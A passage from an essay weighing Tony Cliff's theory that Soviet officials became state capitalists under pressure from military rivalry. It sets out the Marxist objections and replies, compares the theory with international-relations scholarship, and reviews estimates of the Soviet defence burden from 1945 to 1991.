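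Cliff also thought that repression had helped the Soviet Union compete. Stalin could spend a larger share of national income on war than Western governments could, because he could suppress all opposition. During the German invasion he moved millions of workers east with their factories and housed them in holes in the ground. If repression is an advantage in war, rivalry between states may favour those that treat their workers worst.

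*Postscript 1988* (Harman, 1988) summarises the 1964 edition's argument about waste. Planners set targets that factories could hardly meet with the supplies they had. Managers protected themselves by hoarding materials and workers and by hiding how much they could produce, and workers held back effort in case managers suddenly demanded more. The planners knew this and set the targets higher still. Other economists described the same cycle, but Cliff traced it to foreign rivalry. He wrote that "the world competition for power and the tremendous military expenditure" prevented the planners from lowering their targets.

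Even if Cliff was right that competition drove Soviet factories, it did not make them efficient. A boot firm that hoarded leather would lose customers to one that did not, but a Soviet manager who hoarded steel was more likely to meet his target. His country might fall behind, but he would not lose his job. A weakness of using arms competition to explain the excessive targets is that planners who simply wanted their country to grow as fast as possible would also have set them too high.

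Cliff's best evidence from these years is the fate of Georgy Malenkov, the first prime minister after Stalin, who promised more consumer goods at the expense of heavy industry. In January 1955 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, declared heavy industry the paramount task, and Malenkov had to resign two weeks later. Harman reports that light industry and food received 16 to 17 per cent of state industrial investment under the plans of the 1930s, but only about 9 per cent in the 1950s and early 1960s. Cliff thought military and economic competition made this priority unavoidable. But Khrushchev was also removing a rival, and workers lived better under him than under Stalin, since total investment was now so much larger that even a smaller share could fund more consumer goods.

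### Why 1928

Cliff thought that the Soviet Union was a workers' state, though a badly deformed one, until the first five-year plan, when it became capitalist. His main evidence was that consumption had kept up with accumulation before 1928 and that the government sacrificed consumption afterwards.

| | 1913 | 1928 | 1932 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Producer goods (% of industrial output) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
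| "Food baskets" an average monthly wage could buy | 3.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

By Cliff's index, output per worker rose by 85 per cent between 1928 and 1937, while the food that a wage could buy fell by more than half. The state also took more of the peasants' grain harvest, 34.9 per cent in 1936/37 compared with 15.4 per cent in 1927/28, according to Cliff. Its sales tax rose from 15.5 per cent of the value of retail trade in 1928 to 60.7 per cent in 1940.

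Workers lost most of their remaining power in the same years. Before the plan, a factory director had to share authority with the trade union committee and the party cell, and a director who belonged to the party could earn no more than a skilled worker. Strikes were legal, and there were 396 in 1927. The government then put directors in sole charge, abolished the limit on party members' pay and introduced internal passports. Cliff adds that the number of prisoners in labour camps rose from 30,000 in 1928 to at least 8 million in the 1940s. The Soviet archives later showed that the second figure was several times too high, but the number did rise enormously.

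Cliff explained all these changes by the country's poverty. He cited the economist Colin Clark, who estimated that income per working person in Russia in 1913 was only about four fifths of that in England in 1688. A country this poor could industrialise quickly only by holding consumption down, and workers with any control over their factories would have resisted. Officials who wanted rapid industrialisation therefore had to destroy that control. Cliff thought they sincerely believed they were building socialism, but that they became a ruling class by doing the job capitalists had done elsewhere.

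This is a plausible account of why industrialisation and dictatorship in the factory went together, but it is less convincing as evidence that foreign rivals were in control. The Soviet Union had faced hostile powers since 1918, yet real wages rose from 47 per cent of their pre-war level in 1922/23 to 116 per cent in 1928/29. Wages could rise partly because a country recovering from civil war could increase output by restarting idle factories, without building many new ones. Few idle factories were left by the late 1920s. But the officials also had to defeat their opponents in the party before they could choose a new policy. Since the investment drive began before military spending rose, an actual arms race cannot explain its timing, and Cliff has to rely on the threat of a future war and on how far behind the country was.

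### The officials as capitalists

Trotsky had compared the Soviet bureaucracy to a policeman who keeps order in a queue for scarce goods and takes extra for himself. Cliff objected that officials also decided what workers would make and how much of the country's labour would go into machines. He argued that a group with that much power over production was a class, whether or not its members owned shares.

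Cliff went on to claim that Soviet officials were "the personification of capital in its purest form", even though they had no private capital. He argued that exploiters in every class society have lived in luxury off other people's work, but that only capitalism involves accumulation for its own sake, "with the object of standing up to competition". If a corporation stopped paying dividends, which shareholders mostly spend, and reinvested all its profit, it would therefore behave more like a capitalist enterprise. Cliff saw the Soviet state as a corporation of this kind, in which officials lived well but what they consumed mattered much less than what they invested.

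Trotsky had also pointed out that officials could not leave their posts to their children. Cliff replied that ruling classes pass on their privileges in different ways, and that a Soviet official left his son connections instead of the money a merchant would leave. He called Soviet society "bureaucratic state capitalism" to distinguish it from one in which private monopolies had gradually merged into the state.

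As Shachtman had argued, Soviet officials could be a ruling class even if no rival forced them to accumulate. Cliff also claimed that they were a capitalist class. That claim depends on foreign competition, because Cliff himself held that their accumulation was capitalist only if they needed it to withstand rivals.

### If there were no rivals

Cliff agreed with Bukharin that a world trust, a single authority ruling the whole world, would no longer be capitalist. Cliff had found the source of the law of value only in competition between countries. If Stalin's bureaucracy conquered the rest of the world, he wrote, the result would be exploitation without the law of value. In 1948 he added that such a system would prove Marxism wrong, because Marx had expected socialism to replace capitalism. The 1964 edition leaves out this admission and says only that national and social conflicts make a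 world empire very unlikely.

Cliff was less consistent about what would happen if the Soviet Union caught up with its rivals. A poor country can keep using machines to make more machines for a long time without worrying about who will buy the final product. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had argued that capitalism as a whole could grow this way indefinitely. Cliff thought state capitalism could do so only until it had as much industrial plant as the advanced countries. After that it would practically stagnate, like the isolated trust Bukharin had imagined. But that trust stagnated because it had no competitors. Ash and Birch kept buying machinery after they became equally productive. If foreign rivals really determined Soviet investment, catching up would not have ended the pressure on the Soviet Union either.

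Cliff thought that a war economy offered a way out of stagnation, because weapons use up labour and materials without adding to the supply of goods that somebody has to buy. His followers developed this idea into the theory of the permanent arms economy. It gives a government a second reason to arm, which would apply even without a foreign threat. Cliff did not need this second reason to explain arms production in the Soviet Union of his day, which by his own account was still short of almost everything.

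### The constraint and the name

The argument about constraint requires only that a state has dangerous rivals, that its safety depends on what it can produce, and that its labour is limited. It does not depend on any theory of value. Under those conditions, planners may have to hold down consumption even if no firm at home or abroad can take their customers. Cliff explained this better than Bukharin had, because he showed how it could happen in a country with no private firms and very little trade.

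Cliff did not show how strongly arms competition constrained the Soviet plan. His figures for the 1930s establish that accumulation rose and that workers bore the burden, but not that foreign rivals set the amount. He relied on the analogy between the Soviet Union and a firm for that claim.

By calling the system capitalist, Cliff also claimed that Soviet workers were in the same position as workers elsewhere, that socialists should not take the Soviet side in the Cold War, and that the Soviet economy would eventually have crises of its own. The name also led him into difficulties. In 1948 he had argued that labour power in the Soviet Union was not really a commodity, but half a century later, in *Trotskyism after Trotsky*, he named the sale of labour power as one of the two main features of capitalism and said that the Soviet Union had both.

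James Burnham thought that the term "state capitalism" made no sense for an economy without private owners. If the state owns a tenth of a capitalist economy, he argued, the other nine tenths is capitalist, and if the state owns everything, none of it is. Cliff replied that Adam Smith would hardly have recognised Nazi Germany, with its giant monopolies and state control of materials and labour, as the system he had described. Yet Marxists called both capitalist, and Cliff thought that the Soviet economy was closer to Germany's than Germany's was to the one Smith described. This shows that capitalism can change a great deal and keep its name, but not that abolishing private owners, rather than controlling them, was as small a step as the earlier changes.

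Cliff's example of the Pharaoh raises a similar problem. Egypt also had armed rivals, which must have influenced how many men its rulers could spare for pyramids. Cliff could answer that Stalin, unlike ancient rulers, had to keep improving methods of production to survive. That is a real difference, but an economist could describe it as a feature of modern war without calling it capitalism.

The name also affected what Cliff expected next. He regarded state capitalism as the furthest capitalism could develop, and therefore as the last stage before socialism. In 1955 he wrote that a state-owned, planned economy could not return to private ownership, partly because breaking up large state industries would be a technical and economic step backwards. But Russia's government began selling state industries to private owners in 1992.

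## Objections to Cliff, and the replies

Cliff's critics on the left argued that an arms race could not make the Soviet Union capitalist, though they rarely denied that the country was in one or that its workers paid for it. Most still considered it a workers' state that socialists should defend, so both sides had political reasons to care about the label.

### Nobody sells tanks to the enemy

Cliff first circulated his theory inside the Revolutionary Communist Party, a small British Trotskyist group. Its main theorist, Ted Grant, replied a year later in *Against the Theory of State Capitalism* (1949), arguing that value shows itself in exchange. Customers who choose between two makers' boots are comparing the labour in them, whether they know it or not. Nobody chose between Soviet and American tanks in this way. Grant reasoned that if the law of value reached the Soviet Union only from abroad,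 it could govern only the goods the country traded abroad. The arms race might explain why the planners hurried, but not the kind of economy they were running.

Tarbuck (1969), in *The Theory of State Capitalism*, complained that if competition without exchange could express the law of value, so could the Olympic Games. By his figures, foreign trade was only 0.7 per cent of Soviet national income in 1940 and 3.9 per cent in 1964, and less than a fifth of it was with advanced capitalist countries. He also argued that the law of value would have directed Soviet investment into consumer goods and farming, the most profitable branches in a poor country, with machines bought from abroad, whereas the planners did the reverse. This damages Cliff's statement that military competition had "exactly the same" effects as commercial competition, because in the 1930s the two would have pushed Soviet investment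 in opposite directions.

The most careful version came from the Belgian economist Ernest Mandel, the leading theorist of the Trotskyist Fourth International. Mandel (1969) took up Cliff's comparison between the Soviet Union and a big company. The gearbox department of General Motors does not compete with the department that makes car bodies, but the company has to sell cars, which forces it to hold down wages and keep buying better machines. Mandel imagined its workers taking over the company and producing for their own needs, selling only 1 per cent of their output. Capitalists outside would threaten them, so they would have to make weapons and keep redrafting their plans to avoid falling behind. He said this would happen whether the workers governed themselves or "a hideous gang of foremen and engineers" had seized power. But in his view the machinery would no longer be capital, because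 they could go on producing without selling anything.

Mandel concedes that armed rivals would influence how the former General Motors divided its output, which is claim 2 and a weak form of claim 3. But he disputes claim 4, that the system is therefore capitalist.

Chris Harman, a younger theorist in Cliff's organisation, replied in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel* (1969) that Mandel's idea of a commodity was out of date even for the West. He quoted Lenin's remark that a capitalist who works for the defence ministry is not working for a market at all. Monopolies can also set their own prices within limits. Yet nobody thought that an economy with such firms had stopped being capitalist. Harman compared the law of value to the law of gravity. Air resistance prevents a falling object from accelerating at the textbook rate, but any explanation of its fall has to begin with gravity.

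Harman proposed a different test, under which goods become commodities when competition forces each producer to keep reorganising its work to match the others. He argued that a new method in an American aircraft factory forces Soviet factories to change theirs, and vice versa, so Soviet labour is part of a single world system even if the two countries trade no aircraft.

The comparison with Western arms firms is weaker than it looks because, as Tarbuck pointed out, a Western arms manufacturer still hires workers and sells weapons for a profit. Morris, in *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism*, adds that when the British government allocated machine tools during the Second World War, it was protecting an economy in which firms would go back to making profits. Soviet planners had no such economy to protect. In a further reply, *The Mystifications of State Capitalism*,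 Mandel (1970) observed that medieval craftsmen made goods for sale for centuries while hardly changing their methods. Harman's test implies that these goods were not commodities, although they meet every other definition.

Pete Binns, the editor of the party's theoretical journal, later claimed that weapons begin to behave like exchange values when two countries measure them against each other. Morris replies that every war in history has measured economies against each other, but only very crudely. Suppose two countries each have 100 tanks of the same quality, but one spends 1,000 hours of labour on each tank and the other 2,000. Their armies are equal, whereas in a market the second producer would lose out on every sale. The second country's only loss is at home, in the 100,000 extra hours of labour that could have gone into boots or more tanks.

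Mandel also asked by what mechanism the law of value governed the Soviet economy. If it did, he argued, Harman should have been able to show that Soviet prices followed world prices in the long run, or that investment moved to the most profitable industries. Howl (1990) replied in *The law of value and the USSR* that the mechanism was political. Soviet officials compared their economy with their rivals' and changed the plan when they were behind. He quotes a Soviet economist who calculated that industrial productivity had risen from 44 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 55 per cent in 1986, while farm productivity had stayed for years at 20 to 25 per cent.

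This is a sensible account of how foreign rivals could affect a plan, but the process it describes no longer closely resembles a market. Birch loses 50p on every pair of boots even if its owner has never heard of Ash's machine, whereas low Soviet productivity changed the plan only when officials noticed it and decided to act.

The objection therefore succeeds against Cliff's claim that arms competition is a form of the law of value, but it does not affect claims 2 and 3. When Mandel and Harman resumed their argument in 1990, Mandel wrote, in an essay that Socialist Alliance reprints, that the Soviet economy was a hybrid, which the law of value influenced but did not rule.

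### Wages from a single employer

Marx held that capital and wage labour cannot exist without each other. Cliff argued in 1948 that Soviet workers did not really sell their labour power, because they had only one possible employer. His critics could conclude from these two claims that the Soviet Union was not capitalist.

In *New theories of Eastern European class societies* (1980), Binns and Haynes, two of Cliff's supporters, tried to keep his account of Soviet labour while rejecting Marx's condition. They pointed out that Marx had called the plantation owners of the American South capitalists, although slaves did their work, and cited eighteenth-century Russian serfs who produced for the market. If capital could exploit slaves and serfs, they argued, it could exploit Soviet workers whatever their legal position. Howl recalls that Binns later said it would make no difference if the state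 paid its workers in buttons, since the plan had already fixed what they could consume.

Hallas, another leader of the party, thought that the two had made an unwarranted concession. According to Morris, he warned that if labour power was not a commodity, there could be no working class in Marx's sense, and so no capitalism of any kind.

Callinicos gave the fullest reply in *Wage Labour and State Capitalism* (1981), arguing that constant competition requires a kind of worker whom slavery and serfdom cannot supply. An owner who lets a lazy slave starve loses an investment, so the slave gets fed however badly he works. A wage worker can earn more by working harder or learning a new skill, and will starve without a job. Employers also need to move people from shrinking trades into growing ones. Higher wages draw workers to where they are scarce, whereas a serf with a plot of land has little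 reason to leave it.

Slavery therefore suited work that was simple and changed little. Callinicos mentions the silver mines of Athens and the Roman estates that grew grapes and olives. Grain needed more care, so Roman landowners left it to tenants. Callinicos concludes that belonging to a competitive world economy is not enough to make a society capitalist, since that test would erase the differences between a slave plantation and a factory.

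This argument was also a problem for Cliff, who had called the Soviet Union capitalist because it competed with other countries. Workers' Liberty (2011), a Trotskyist publication hostile to Cliff's party, notes that Binns and Haynes had been defending the orthodox version of his theory. Callinicos could defend Cliff's conclusion only by showing that Soviet workers did sell their labour power.

The evidence for a Soviet labour market is quite good. Callinicos found that factories competed for workers with illegal bonuses. Howl adds that oil workers in Siberia could earn three times the national average, which would have been pointless if the state could have just sent people there. Labour turnover was high in the 1930s, and the government's scheme to recruit peasants for industry never replaced the flow of peasants who moved to the towns on their own. The harsh labour laws of the period also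 suggest that workers had been leaving their jobs often enough to alarm the government.

But this labour market was unusual. Trade unions did not bargain over pay, and there was no large pool of unemployed people to hold wages down. Mandel observed that wages fell when unemployment disappeared and rose fastest after the war, when some unemployment returned, the opposite of what supply and demand would normally produce. Money was also worth less to workers who could not find anything to buy. In the 1970s household savings grew more than twice as fast as wages.

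Callinicos has the stronger argument about Soviet workers, because people who can choose between factories are not slaves, even if every factory has the same owner. But his argument changes the theory, which now requires two things of capitalism, wage labour at home and competition with other producers. In 1948 Cliff had claimed only that the Soviet Union met the second condition, which helps to explain why he later said that it met both.

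The dispute matters much less for the question of whether state control escapes competition. A government that needs 40 units of labour for arms has the same problem whether it hires workers or conscripts them. Howl cites a study that found the labour camps grew fastest in 1930–31 and 1937–39, when free workers were hardest to find. The Soviet government used both wages and forced labour to meet a single plan.

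### Rome, Carthage and Peter the Great

If arming against rivals is enough to make a ruler a capitalist, as Cliff's argument implies, there have been capitalists for thousands of years. Sparta organised its citizens' lives around war. Feudal kings squeezed their peasants to pay for castles and cavalry, and Peter the Great, one of Kontorovich's examples, built ironworks with serf labour to supply his army. Mandel made the same objection, using the rivalries between Rome and Carthage and between Venice and Byzantium.

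The objection also applies to future workers' states. Grant and Tarbuck both said that any workers' state with hostile neighbours would have to make weapons. Tarbuck concluded that, by Cliff's reasoning, no workers' state could exist while even one capitalist country threatened it. He was also unconvinced by Cliff's evidence that the Soviet Union had sacrificed consumption to accumulation, because, he argued, a farmer who saves wheat for next year's sowing does the same.

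Harman replied that ancient rivalries did not keep changing the way people worked. Romans and Carthaginians fought for more than a century, but Roman farmers and craftsmen did not have to reorganise their work every few years to keep up with new methods in Carthage. The distinction is sound, although there were exceptions. The Greek historian Polybius says the Romans built their first large fleet by copying a Carthaginian warship that had run aground. But they could use much the same design for years, whereas an air force that stopped copying new designs in 1935 would have been obsolete by 1941.

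Peter the Great is a harder case for Harman, because he brought in foreign experts and copied Western shipbuilding and ironmaking methods. One could reply that he did not have to keep doing this at anything like Stalin's pace, but that is a difference of degree and comes largely from modern technology. It shows that military rivalry has become much more demanding since 1700, but not that the rivals have become capitalists.

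On workers' states, Howl replies that the workers in a real one would decide how much consumption to give up for defence and would not pursue accumulation for its own sake. So two countries might build identical steelworks under identical threats, and only the one ruled by officials would be capitalist. This brings back Bukharin's two tests of 1915, which class controls production and whether the economy still has competitors. Howl uses competition to explain why both countries build steelworks, but he calls a country capitalist or not according to which class rules it. That is a defensible use of "capitalist", but Cliff based claim 4 on competition.

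A country's arms spending could still depend on who decides it. Grant thought that a healthy workers' state would probably arm less than Stalin did, because it would appeal to workers in the countries that threatened it. Voters might also accept more risk of invasion than a dictator would. But even a democracy would need twice the labour to match the arms output of a rival that was twice as productive.

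### States without a common authority

Several scholars who were not writing about Cliff explained this kind of pressure without using the concept of capital. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states compete because no government stands above them. Each must provide for its own safety, so a state that ignores what the others are doing endangers itself. Waltz took the idea from economics, where a market puts similar pressure on firms whatever their owners are like.

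Waltz thought this competition makes states more alike. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan copied the Prussian military staff system. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz inferred that they were outside the immediate area of competition.

The Bolsheviks were another of his examples. Trotsky, the first Soviet foreign minister, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. In 1922 Lenin sent a diplomat to a conference with the capitalist powers and advised him to avoid "big words". The new state had found that it needed agreements with its enemies and began to behave as other states did.

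The sociologist Charles Tilly studied how European rulers paid for their wars. A king who wanted a bigger army needed money, food and recruits, so he built an administration to collect them, which also made the state stronger at home. Rulers who could not keep up tended to lose their territory. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

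In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly added that rulers under similar pressure used different methods. The Dutch could borrow from rich merchants, but Russia had few, so its rulers forced nobles to serve and bound peasants to the land. Given this history, Stalin's treatment of the peasants looks less new and less like a product of capitalism.

Theda Skocpol, another American sociologist, applied a similar idea to revolutions. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) she argued that military pressure from more advanced countries had helped break the old governments of France, Russia and China. In each case the revolutionaries then built a larger, more centralised state, which was better at mobilising people for war. Skocpol accepted that capitalism influences rivalry between states, but held that the rivalry is older than capitalism and has causes of its own.

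Waltz's argument is the most damaging objection to claim 4 because it explains what Cliff saw more simply. It supports claim 2 and gives a reason to expect some version of claim 3. It also makes competitive pressure harder to escape than Bukharin and Cliff thought. Both expected rivalry between states to end when socialism replaced capitalism around the world. If Waltz is right, a world of socialist states would still be dangerous as long as each had an army and no common authority could restrain them.

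In 1928 Stalin assumed that workers' governments in Germany and France would not threaten him. The conflict between the Soviet Union and China later tested a similar assumption. Both countries had nationalised their industry and claimed to be building socialism, yet their troops fought each other on the Ussuri River in March 1969. Harman wrote that year that each economy was partly organised for defence against the other. He could fit this into his theory because he considered both countries state capitalist. Waltz could have explained the conflict without knowing what kind of economy either country had.

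Cliff's supporters can reply that Waltz explains why states copy one another's weapons, but not why there is always something new to copy. Harman and Howl would say that capitalist firms supply the new things, because they have to keep changing their methods to survive. If so, capitalism sets the pace of modern military rivalry even where it does not cause it. This is probably partly true, since Soviet factories of the 1930s depended heavily on American and German machinery. But governments also create new weapons. The atomic bomb came out of a government project, and the Soviet Union, which had no private firms, was the first country to put a satellite into orbit.

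The comparison between states and firms is also limited because, as Waltz himself acknowledged, states disappear much less often. A badly run state usually lasts much longer than a badly run firm. Even Tilly's figures imply that fewer than one European state in a hundred disappeared in an average year, and some of those disappeared through a royal marriage rather than a defeat.

### Waste on the factory floor

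Hillel Ticktin, who founded the journal *Critique*, began with the poor quality of Soviet goods. He argued that the Soviet Union had neither a market nor a real plan. Workers could not strike or organise, but labour was so short that managers could seldom sack them. Workers used the little power they had to work slowly and carelessly. Managers hid this in their reports, so planners based the next plan on false information. Ticktin thought this waste was the central feature of the system, which had to keep a huge number of people busy repairing badly made machines.

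Waste of this kind compounds from one factory to the next. Suppose that a fifth of a mill's steel is useless, that a fifth of the machines made from the rest do not work, and that a fifth of the boots made on the working machines fall apart. The shops then receive only about half the good boots that the steel could have provided (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51). Official figures may still show that all three factories met their targets.

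A Soviet factory had to accept the steel that planners assigned to it, and the mill that made it got paid. Soviet workers wasted much of their time, which is odd if world competition dictated how they used it, as Cliff thought.

Binns and Haynes objected that Ticktin equated the law of value with profit, competition and the market, a standard so strict that the modern West would not be capitalist either. This does not answer Ticktin's evidence. Howl offers two better replies. He cites economists who found that the Soviet Union allocated its resources not much less efficiently than Western countries, partly because managers bartered supplies among themselves at rates that reflected real costs. He also blames much of the waste on competition, because planners trying to catch up with the West started more projects than the country could finish. When materials ran out, they stopped work on some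 projects to complete the rest, and then began again.

But planners could fall into this cycle without a foreign rival. The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that it arose because socialist managers did not fear bankruptcy. A manager who asked for a new plant gained prestige and resources if he got it and lost nothing if it failed, so managers asked for more investment than the country could afford. Howl would need to show that the cycle was worse when foreign threats were greater.

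*What was the USSR?*, published in the journal Aufheben, accepts most of Ticktin's description of the Soviet Union but still calls the country capitalist. It begins with the usual path of capital, in which a firm spends money on labour and materials, produces goods, and then has to sell them. The sale is the risky step, because buyers can refuse. In the Soviet Union the plan had already named the buyer, so the money followed almost automatically. Workers still produced for a wage and had no control over what they made, but the goods didn't have to be well made to be sold. Aufheben calls the result deformed value. The conflict between workers and managers, which in the West might have led to strikes or bankruptcies, led to bad workmanship instead.

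Aufheben's account explains how a Soviet factory worked more convincingly than Cliff's model of the USSR as one big firm. It also makes foreign competition less important, because the mechanism it describes is entirely domestic.

The objection is strong against the idea that rivals determined *s/v*, the division of the working day between the workers' consumption and the surplus, because workers who could quietly do less had some influence over that ratio. It is weaker against the claim that rivals pushed up total investment. A government that wastes a fifth of its machinery has to build a quarter more to end up with the same amount, so inefficiency could have increased the burden of competition.

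The waste was also uneven. The armed forces stationed their own inspectors in weapons factories, with the power to refuse bad work. Trotsky had noticed in the 1930s that the army got better goods than the shops did. Pressure from foreign military competition therefore reached some factories, mostly those that made military goods.

### How much choice the rulers had

Harman saw the size of Soviet heavy industry as a sign of compulsion. Mandel had said that officials ran the economy for their own consumption, and also that a planned economy has an "inner logic" that calls for maximum output. Harman replied that people, not plans, want things, and that the privileges of Soviet officials did not require hundreds of millions of tons of iron and steel. He concluded that only the pressure of foreign ruling classes could explain production on that scale.

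This is a good criticism of Mandel's phrase, but it does not rule out other motives. Mandel answered that ordinary people in a poor country also had an interest in more machines, which would eventually make more goods for them. He added that some of the pressure came from inside the country. In the winter of 1927–28 richer peasants held back their grain, and the government feared that private traders and farmers would bring capitalism back.

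Mandel then argued that if Stalin was mainly trying to match Western armaments, as Harman claimed, he went about it badly. Collectivisation threw farming and industry into confusion, and the state invested so much that output was lower than it would have been at a lower rate of investment. Better-paid workers would also have worked better. Mandel thought that Trotsky's programme would have produced a stronger arms industry, so the needs of competition could not explain why Stalin rejected it, whereas the officials' wish to keep their power could. He also accused Harman of accepting Stalin's own excuse, because if only low wages could build an arms industry, and only an arms industry could stop Hitler, then Stalin had been right.

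Nobody can know how Trotsky's programme would have turned out, but part of Mandel's case has some support. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen simulated the Soviet economy of the 1930s without collectivisation and found that industry could have grown almost as fast. If that is correct, Stalin did not need collectivisation, his most destructive policy, to keep up with rival states.

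A bad response to competition can still be a response. Birch's owner might borrow money to buy the wrong machine, but he would then go bankrupt and his competitors would carry on. Stalin could persist with damaging mistakes for more than a decade, and his state survived the war that followed, with help from powerful allies. Military competition did not force him to correct them soon enough to determine his policy.

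Grant had noticed a similar difficulty in Cliff's dates. He argued that foreign pressure was stronger before 1928 than after it, because the Soviet economy was weaker and had many more private businesses. If this pressure could turn a workers' state into a capitalist one, it should have done so earlier. Harman replied that until 1924 the Bolsheviks had expected revolutions in other countries to rescue them. For a few years after that they tried to ignore the capitalist world, but in 1928 they could no longer do so. He agreed that the change was not automatic, since Bukharin's supporters and part of the left opposition had resisted it.

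Harman's reply makes Cliff's date defensible but weakens claim 3. By his account, Soviet leaders responded to a hostile world with three quite different policies in about ten years. Howl says competition determined the officials' decisions even though the officials made them politically. Yet the quarrel of 1928 shows these decisions also depended on who controlled the party.

The weaker version of the claim, that pressure from abroad took resources away from food production, holds up, and Harman found good evidence for it. According to a Soviet statement on the 1969 plan, the international situation had prevented the government from investing as much in agriculture as it had intended. But farm investment was still higher in 1969 than in 1968, and by 1972 the government was signing treaties with the United States to limit some of the most expensive weapons.

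## The Cold War and the Soviet collapse as a test, 1945 to 1991

After 1945 the Soviet Union had the kind of rival that Cliff's theory requires. In 1928 the danger was years away and nobody knew which country it would come from, but from the late 1940s the rival was the United States, which was rich, heavily armed and open about its military budget. If rivalry between states determined how much the Soviet Union accumulated, Soviet military spending should have followed American spending, and Soviet leaders who relaxed their military effort should have suffered for it.

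### What the arms effort cost

Ellman reports the historian Simonov's estimate that military and security spending was about a quarter of national income in Stalin's last years. He also reports an estimate by Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Soviet defence industry, that military spending was 14 to 16 per cent of gross national product (GNP) at the end of the Soviet period. The fall was probably smaller than it looks. Soviet statisticians left most services out of national income, so in 1980 it came to only 73 per cent of GNP. At that ratio, a quarter of national income is about 18 per cent of GNP. Simonov's figure also includes the security police, so the military share alone was lower.

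The published Soviet budget was useless as a guide to defence spending. In the 1970s and early 1980s it put that spending at 17 to 18 billion roubles a year, which was 2.8 per cent of GNP in 1980. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this "a transparent lie". Officials had moved weapons purchases and military research into the budget for the civilian economy. Gorbachev later wrote that only two or three people had access to the real figures, and that even Politburo members did not. Most officials therefore did not know what the arms effort cost, which is a problem for Howl's argument that they passed competitive pressure on through the plan.

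The Central Intelligence Agency counted Soviet weapons and soldiers, worked out what each would cost in dollars, and converted the total into roubles. In the mid-1970s it obtained a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, more than twice its own estimate. It then roughly doubled its estimate of the defence burden, though it said it had already been revising its prices. It had concluded that each weapon used up more of the Soviet economy than it had thought, not that there were more weapons.

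Soviet officials published a more honest budget in 1989, but it still understated the military burden because the state subsidised weapons factories and their suppliers. The economist Dmitri Steinberg calculated that the weapons the armed forces bought for 34 billion roubles in 1988 really cost 79 billion.

The highest figure comes from a 13-page typed report dated January 1981 and signed by a provincial party official named Konoplev. Somebody sent a photocopy to the British economist Peter Wiles in 1991 or 1992, and Harrison published its contents after Wiles died. The report puts military spending in 1980, excluding items such as pensions and construction, at 22 per cent of GNP, close to Germany's level in 1939.

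| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | % of GNP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Konoplev report, adjusted by Harrison | 138.1 | 22.3 |
| CIA | 94.0 | 15.2 |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1 |
| Soviet budget, as restated in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9 |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8 |

The Konoplev report is hard to trust. Nobody had heard of the commission that supposedly wrote it, and Konoplev's known committee work concerned housing. The figures are also too neat for real accounts, with spending rising by exactly 6.36 billion roubles three years running and the upkeep of the armed forces taking exactly 40 per cent of the total. Harrison suspects that the defence ministry gave Konoplev's staff only rough percentages, but he cannot rule out a forgery. The CIA's figure of about 15 per cent, which agrees with Cooper's, is a safer basis for argument.

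### Structural militarisation

Even 15 per cent leaves out part of the cost. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, used the term "structural militarisation" for an economy that permanently subordinates civilian industry to preparation for war. Suppose a boot factory needs ten machines for its ordinary output, but the war plan requires it to be able to make 50 per cent more. It keeps five extra machines idle and a warehouse full of leather that it may not use. The defence budget includes none of this, so the factory looks inefficient.

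The practice had worked once. According to Ellman, pre-war planning for mobilisation was one reason the Soviet Union made four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany in 1942, although it had just lost much of its territory. The survivors understandably went on preparing for the same kind of war. But Shlykov also thought that the country held far more weapons than it needed. If he was right, fear of rivals explains why the Soviet Union armed but not the size of its arsenal.

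### The burden and the rival

By CIA estimates, Soviet output grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1950s but by only about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. It reached 57 per cent of the American level in 1970 and then fell further behind. The United States spent about 5 per cent of its output on defence in 1980 and about 6 per cent at the height of Ronald Reagan's build-up. A country with 57 per cent of American output would have to spend 10.5 per cent of its own to match that 6 per cent. Competing with a richer country therefore accounts for two thirds or more of the Soviet defence burden.

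The rest has several possible explanations. The historian Trachtenberg (2014) points out in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that the Soviet Union also faced America's wealthy allies and a hostile China. Its generals expected to lose a long war against such opponents, so they wanted forces that could win a short one. But Soviet leaders also chose some of their commitments. Ellman accepts that they were often fearful but adds that they expanded when they had the chance, as in Africa in the 1970s.

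The trend does not fit the strong form of claim 3 well. Trachtenberg reports that in the 1970s Soviet military spending grew by 2.5 per cent a year and the economy by 2.7 per cent. American military spending fell during those years as the Vietnam War wound down, but Soviet spending kept growing. Soviet weapons purchases levelled off late in the decade, after the country had reached military parity. The Soviet armed forces seem to have received a fairly steady share of the economy whatever the Americans did.

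Harrison doubts that the military burden caused the slowdown. If a government pays for arms by cutting consumption, people live worse, but output can grow as fast as before. If it cuts investment, growth should slow only until the economy has adjusted to a smaller stock of machinery. A heavy but stable burden can therefore keep a country poor without making its growth rate fall for thirty years. Harrison acknowledges that Soviet industry may have been less adaptable than this reasoning assumes.

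Ellman gives other causes. The villages had fewer new workers to supply, and oil and gas had to come from more remote places. The state also no longer received the reparations that, by one estimate, supplied half the machines in its industrial investment projects from 1946 to 1950. Discipline weakened too. In 1942 Stalin sent an official named Baibakov to the southern oilfields and told him he would die if the Germans captured a working well or if he destroyed one they did not reach. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, a ministry about to miss its target could often get it lowered. Foreign rivals still threatened the state, but its managers now felt much less of that pressure.

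### Kidron's permanent arms economy

Marxists in the West saw arms spending differently. They had expected another slump after 1945, but the longest boom in the history of capitalism followed. Michael Kidron, Cliff's brother-in-law and collaborator, argued from 1961 that military budgets were sustaining the boom. Choonara, in *The monetary and the military*, traces the idea to the American Trotskyist Edward Sard, who wrote about a "permanent war economy" in 1944.

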